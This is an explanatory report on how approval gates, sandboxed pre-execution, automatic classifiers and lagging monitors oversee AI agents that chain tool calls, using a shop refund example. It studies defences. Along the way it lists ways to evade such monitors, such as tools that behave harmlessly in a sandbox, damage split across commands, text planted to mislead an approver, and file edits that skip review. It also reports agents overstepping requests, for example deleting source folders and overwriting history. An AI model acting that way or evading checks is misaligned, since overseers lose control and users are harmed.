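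The gate also doesn't check whether an effect is a good idea. Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 jobs with invalid content, and Atomix committed all 22. When they added a check just before the commit, it stopped all of them. A person's approval could go in the same place.

If a job holds two irreversible effects, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the refund could go through and the email fail. Atomix would then record the job as partly completed. Sending the email first would be worse, because the customer might get a receipt for a refund that never arrived.

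A system can also hold an action until the beliefs behind it are settled. MemTX, a memory system by Li and colleagues, blocks a refund while the agent's belief that the customer is owed one is still provisional. The agent gets the reason for the block and can confirm the belief, drop it or resolve a conflict before trying again. This might reveal an earlier refund that contradicts the belief, if the system had stored a record of it and recognised the conflict.

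### Running a command before approving it

Approving a command is difficult because its text may not reveal what it does. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but a project's instructions can make it delete the source code too. YoloFS and Caper run such commands and show their effects before anything becomes permanent.

YoloFS, the file system by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user commits them. After each command, the agent gets a list of what changed and can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes. YoloFS therefore combines holding with undo, and nobody has to repair the real files.

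The agent reversed the damage in eight of the 11 tasks where a harmless-looking command did hidden damage. It accepted the changes in the other three, in one case because it treated deleting the source folder as a normal part of publishing a project. YoloFS held those changes for approval, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine file tasks, the user had to respond 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times with Claude Code alone, and success rates were almost the same.

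#### Caper's independent approver

Caper gives the decision to a separate approver instead of the agent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe the process:

1. The agent proposes a command, and Caper saves the state of its isolated workspace.
2. Caper runs the command there, with the network switched off, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of the files that changed, the secrets that the command read and the connections that it attempted.
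4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows it, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, such as leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext, which they built from Zhong and colleagues' tasks, has 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

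| | No approval | YoloFS | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 19.7% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | 71.6% | 35.3% | 7.8% |
| Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | 17.6% | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Safe twins blocked | None | None | 1.0% |

The six existing systems in the comparison, including YoloFS, had harm rates of 14.8–21.2% on SABER and 35.3–94.1% on YoloFS-Ext. Wu and colleagues had corrected SABER's scoring, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%. Caper's caution reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent safely completed, from 57.4% with no approval to 48.6%.

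The report of effects mattered most for avoiding false alarms. Without it, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked the same share when a model predicted the effects, although prediction reduced harm as much as observation did. If human reviewers respond similarly, showing them what a command did could prevent many needless refusals.

#### Is the comparison with YoloFS fair?

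Under YoloFS, the agent had to recognise and undo its own mistakes. It went back to an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it never went back, 33 ended in harm. The undo worked well when the agent used it, so the weak point was the agent's judgement.

However, Wu and colleagues judged the files as the agent left them, before the user's final review. A careful user could have rejected some or all of the remaining damage, so the harm after review could be lower than 35.3%. They also reproduced only the agent's side of YoloFS and blocked nothing. The full system can ask the user before a command reads a sensitive file, and the lack of this check probably explains part of YoloFS's poor result on SABER, where some tasks involve leaked passwords. The comparison is good evidence against relying on an agent to undo its own mistakes,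 but weaker evidence against YoloFS as a whole.

#### Time and limits

Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report, about the same as without it. Running and saving everything in the isolated workspace added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. The approver is a language model, so these times don't show how long a person would need to read the report.

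Caper can restore only the files in its own workspace. With the network off, an approver reviewing an attempted refund would see a failed connection instead of a receipt. Caper also checks only shell commands, the text commands an agent gives to a computer, so an agent that overwrote a settings file with its editing tool would bypass it.

Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper. Such an attacker could write a tool that runs harmlessly in the isolated workspace and does damage later, split the damage across several innocent-looking commands, or plant text in the report to mislead the approver.

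### The refund both ways

Suppose the agent wants to refund $60 on order 5172, and the member of staff takes 30 minutes to answer.

| | Act first | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | The shop pays the refund and sends the email | The agent finds the order, and the refund and the email wait |
| Staff approve after 30 minutes | Nothing more happens | The shop pays the refund and sends the email |
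| Staff refuse after 30 minutes | The shop tries to recover $60 and sends a correction | The system discards both, and the customer sees nothing |

Acting first is better for every customer whose refund the staff approve, and holding is better whenever they refuse. If p is the chance of approval, W is what the wait costs the shop on an approved refund, and L is the loss that remains after it has tried to undo a bad one, holding is cheaper when

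(1 − p)L > pW

Suppose staff approve 19 refunds in 20. The shop recovers the money from half of the refused ones, and each attempt costs $5 in staff time. L is $35, so holding is cheaper if the 30-minute wait costs the shop less than about $1.84 per approved refund. For a $600 refund, the threshold rises to about $16. This supports the common practice of letting small refunds through and holding large ones. The false email adds to L in both cases, but the amount is hard to estimate in dollars.

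If the refund is held, the receipt number that the email needs doesn't exist yet. In Atomix, the agent would get only a notice that the refund was in the queue. A model might mistake that notice for success and tell the customer that the money was on its way. A pipelined email that contains a promise for the receipt number avoids this, because it has to wait for the refund.

The shop could also mix the two methods by paying the refund immediately and holding only the email. The customer would get the money sooner, and after a refusal the shop would have no false message to correct. It would still have to recover the $60, so this makes sense only while it can cancel the refund on its own.

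### Choosing a method for each effect

Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The examples here apply their classes to the shop.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Look up an order | Act |
| Restorable | Edit a private draft | Act, then tell a person |
| Compensable | Book a courier with a known cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved earlier |
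| Hard to recover | Change someone's access rights | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Email a customer | Never act without authorisation |

Sorting actions this way doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, the agents would have had to ask for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

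Undo suits changes to private files and records, as long as the system has saved the earlier version and can tell whether anyone has edited the current one since. It can also suit bookings with a known cancellation fee, if the shop is willing to pay it. In these cases it helps to work out the undo steps beforehand. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that derives the steps for reversing an action and shows them before anyone approves it, so a reviewer who sees no workable way to reverse the action can ask for it to be held. The screen should also show which effects the system can't reverse, as the undo window does in the design that *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes.

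Holding effects until approval suits emails, public posts, large refunds and other effects that are hard to undo but can wait. It works best near the end of a job, when few later steps need the real result. For example, an agent can write a whole batch of customer emails, and a person can read them together before any are sent.

Some actions suit neither method. An agent's reading of a password can't be undone, and holding back the contents of a file leaves the agent with nothing to work on. YoloFS, by Zhong and colleagues, therefore stops the command and asks for approval before it opens a sensitive file. The same problem arises when an agent needs a supplier's reply to choose its next step, because a message held in an outbox gets no reply. If the action is also urgent, such as buying the last seat on a flight, even a short wait may make it pointless. The agent then has to stop and ask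 someone who can answer quickly, or act within limits that a person set in advance.

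## Can automatic reviewers and monitors keep pace with chained actions?

Software can answer an approval request within seconds at any hour, so a team could replace its human approver with an automatic reviewer. How much oversight it would lose depends on how many bad actions the person was catching.

### How often do people catch a bad action?

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

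A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random catches about one of the harmful ones, but also approves 97% of requests, just as the perfect reviewer does.

Anthropic accepts that most of its prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve by reflex. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them and only 3% of the individual requests. This difference is weak evidence of reflexive approval, since people may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else. It's more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

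A better test is to plant a bad request and see whether the reviewer notices, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

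Two smaller studies found more careful reviewers.

| Study | Bad requests | Share that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 20 people with an ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

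The tasks differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that people look harder when bad requests are common. Bad requests are rare in everyday use, which makes Anthropic's study more realistic on that point. However, its testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which makes it less realistic. Anthropic also had a product to promote.

Some of the approvals in Yan's study weren't really mistakes. The study counted any action beyond the assigned task as "bad", including calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed that call, but they refused 68% of the other bad actions.

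#### Better prompts and fewer prompts

What the prompt shows also matters. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. That request looks fine by itself because the problem lies in how the agent made the file. They tested four displays, with 20 people each.

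| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The extra information clearly helped. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the study was too small to rule out no difference. When a request queues for 30 minutes, another 17 seconds of reading adds little delay and is worth it for fewer mistakes. The poor results with short prompts also fit the file accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected. User review contributed to the accidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't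 make the effect clear.

Sending every action to a human reviewer can let more dangerous actions through than sending only some. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer and the automatic filter together let through 57% of dangerous actions when every action went to the reviewer, and 42% when the filter sent only 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumption that people tire, and Turan presents it that way. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% suggests the assumption is sound, although real reviewers may decline in a different pattern.

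With a pipelined chain, the gate can show the refund and the email together, so the job needs one review instead of two.

### How auto mode decides

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this default to every plan.

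Auto mode handles each action as follows:

1. **Reading and searching files** passes by rule, because it changes nothing. Actions that the user has allowed in advance also pass, unless the user's rule is so broad that it would allow almost any code.
2. **Edits inside the project folder** also pass by rule, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. **Everything else**, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow the action. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.
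4. **After a block**, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a code repository is public.

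In the refund job, such a classifier would receive the staff member's instruction and a request to refund $60 on order 5172, but not the order record. This would prevent a note planted in the record from misleading it directly, but the classifier would also miss a genuine note saying that the shop had already paid the refund.

The classifier also can't tell whether the agent found the order number or made it up. A pipelined call would partly fix this, because its placeholder shows that the number comes from the order lookup. But the placeholder would also hide the $60 from the classifier, as it does from a human reviewer, unless the classifier ran at the refund tool.

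Auto mode's classifier already evaluates some chains as a unit. If the agent joins several shell commands in one line, the classifier evaluates the whole line as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script would do.

### How many dangerous actions does it miss?

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions it allowed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which the agent went too far | 17% |
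| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The planted commands in the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions that followed deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's own evaluation, which covered only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

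In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode is better than a distracted person at spotting obvious dangers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The 81% comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave the agent requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs had similar names.

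| State-changing actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that passed by rule | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows a gap in the design. The classifier could block the agent from cancelling someone else's job with the usual command. But if that command wasn't available, the agent might delete the job from a file in the project folder, and that edit wasn't reviewed. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier.

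Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They also ran the test before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Even so, the spread in the results suggests that auto mode is much better at recognising an obviously destructive command than at working out which of several similar targets the user meant. Refunding the wrong order is a mistake about the target.

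#### What a stricter reviewer costs

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested reviewers on calls an agent might make that its task didn't need. They gave each reviewer both necessary and unnecessary calls for 97 everyday tasks, such as updating a rent payment. An unnecessary call that irreversibly moved money counted 27 times as much as a harmless read.

| Reviewer | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Change in tasks completed |
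|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30% | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 11% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 10% | 0 |
| CaMeL | 9% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8% | −11.3 points |

Auto mode was the most permissive. A simple rule that allowed any call to a tool the task needed, whatever the arguments, would have scored 36%. But auto mode interfered little with legitimate work. Progent, which checks calls against a written policy, did better on both measures, although it lowered task completion by about 20 points in Zhang and colleagues' dispute tests. The comparison isn't quite even, because Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on the calls its agent agreed to make.

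Codex has a similar feature called auto-review, which OpenAI also uses for persistent agents that it runs itself. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks with planted instructions succeeded 19.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% with auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so that result is due more to the models' own resistance than to the reviewer.

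#### Following data through the chain

Like CaMeL, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built tracks where data came from. It records every tool call and marks each file the agent creates as derived from everything the agent used to make it. If report.csv contains raw invoice rows, it stays marked as derived from them when the agent renames it, and any file the agent copies it into gets the same mark.

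Before each sensitive action, the monitor compares this history with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The strict version blocks the action unless the result is "allowed". It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and for one agent it reduced the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%.

This method should suit pipelined chains, because each placeholder already names the call that its value comes from. A monitor could work out much of the history before the chain starts, though nobody appears to have tried this.

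### Checks that need neither a model nor a person

A short program can catch some mechanical mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks whether a shell command's syntax is valid, whether the tool exists, and whether the tool accepts the given options. On 9,930 commands, the program took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command once it had read a tool's help text.

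| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and existence of the tool | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, but skipping one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms came from the third check, because help texts don't list every option. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two checks, and giving a warning when it fails only the third. False blocks matter even more for chains. If each valid command had an independent 7% chance of being falsely blocked, a chain of four would be stopped 25% of the time and a chain of ten 52% of the time.

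Althoubi also tested edits to code files. After a file had shifted by one line, instructions to replace lines by number went wrong without any error message in 99.1% of cases. Instructions that quoted the text to be replaced and required an exact match either worked or failed visibly. A refund permit that names the order and the amount relies on the same idea.

These three checks test only whether an action is valid, so a harmful command, such as one that deletes every order, could pass them all. Althoubi generated the invalid commands artificially, so agents' real mistakes may be harder to catch. For the shop, the most useful exact check is probably whether the order already has a refund on record. That check works only if the refund is recorded in a structured field rather than a free-text note.

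### How far does a chain get before a monitor reacts?

A blocking monitor works as an automatic approval gate, so it adds its own delay to every action it reviews. A lagging monitor avoids this delay but flags an action only after it has run.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns only that auto mode may slightly affect the speed of tool calls. For a rough calculation, suppose each review takes 3.2 seconds, the median for the approver in Caper.

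| What the blocking monitor reviews | Pipelined refund job |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 s |
| The whole chain, once | 10.3 s |
| The refund and the email separately | 13.5 s |
| All four calls separately | 19.9 s |

Reviewing every call adds 12.8 seconds, more than the 9.3 seconds pipelining saves over the ordinary loop. A two-stage design like Anthropic's shortens the delay. If the first stage takes time b<sub>1</sub>, the second takes b<sub>2</sub>, and a share q of actions needs the second, the average delay per action is b<sub>1</sub> + q × b<sub>2</sub>. In Anthropic's test, the first stage flagged 8.5% of safe actions. At that rate, if the stages took 0.3 and 3 seconds, the average delay would be about 0.56 seconds, or 2.2 seconds for the four calls.

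#### The exposure formula

With a lagging monitor, the number of actions that an agent completes before a halt is

exposure = action rate × monitor delay

The delay runs from the suspicious action until the agent stops. It includes the time to notice the problem, any time a person takes to respond to the alarm, and the time the halt takes to reach the tools.

Suppose the refund chain completes one call per second, and the monitor reports on each call 10 seconds after it finishes.

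| Time | The chain | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Finds the customer | |
| 2 s | Finds the order | |
| 3 s | Pays the refund | |
| 4 s | Sends the email | |
| 11 s | | Reports on the customer lookup |
| 12 s | | Reports on the order lookup |
| 13 s | | Reports on the refund |

The formula gives an exposure of ten actions, but the chain has only four, so all four finish seven seconds before the first report.

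In the ordinary loop, the agent completes a call about every 4.1 seconds. The monitor's report on the customer lookup would arrive after about 14 seconds, too late to stop the refund but just in time to stop the email. The model's thinking time between calls gives a slow monitor some chance to catch up, and chaining removes that time.

For an agent that works without a break, the exposure looks like this:

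| Monitor delay | Ordinary loop, one call every 4.1 s | Chained calls, one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.2 actions | 1 action |
| 10 seconds | 2.4 actions | 10 actions |
| 5 minutes | 73 actions | 300 actions |
| 1 day | About 21,000 actions | 86,400 actions |

#### What developers do with slower monitors

AI companies monitor their own agents with systems that lag behind the agents' actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. The stated aim is to let people intervene before an incident escalates, a more modest goal than stopping the first harmful action. Anthropic lists automatic offline monitoring of its employees' Claude Code use among its safeguards. Offline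 monitoring reviews records of what agents have already done.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that these systems are hard to judge from outside. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of agents' output that they monitor and the share of test attacks that reach human review. A shop with chained refunds would also need to know the delay between an action and its review.

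#### Giving a slow monitor time to act

Slowing the whole agent down is a poor remedy. If a monitor takes 10 seconds to review each action, ensuring that only one action at a time can run before it is reviewed would limit the agent to one call every 10 seconds, less than half the speed of the ordinary loop.

It would be faster to hold only the actions that can't be undone. The server could run the two lookups without waiting, then hold the refund until the monitor has reported on both lookups, about 10 seconds later. If the monitor also checks the email's wording and the placeholder for its receipt number in that time, the server can release the refund and the email together. This adds about 10 seconds to the job, compared with 40 if every call waited for a 10-second review. This combination is untested, but it needs only a monitor and a gate that can hold calls.

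The shop can also limit how much money is at risk before the monitor reacts. If an agent can issue one refund of up to $50 per minute and the monitor takes ten minutes to react, about $500 is at risk. A cap of two refunds in any ten minutes would reduce that to about $100 without slowing down the lookups.
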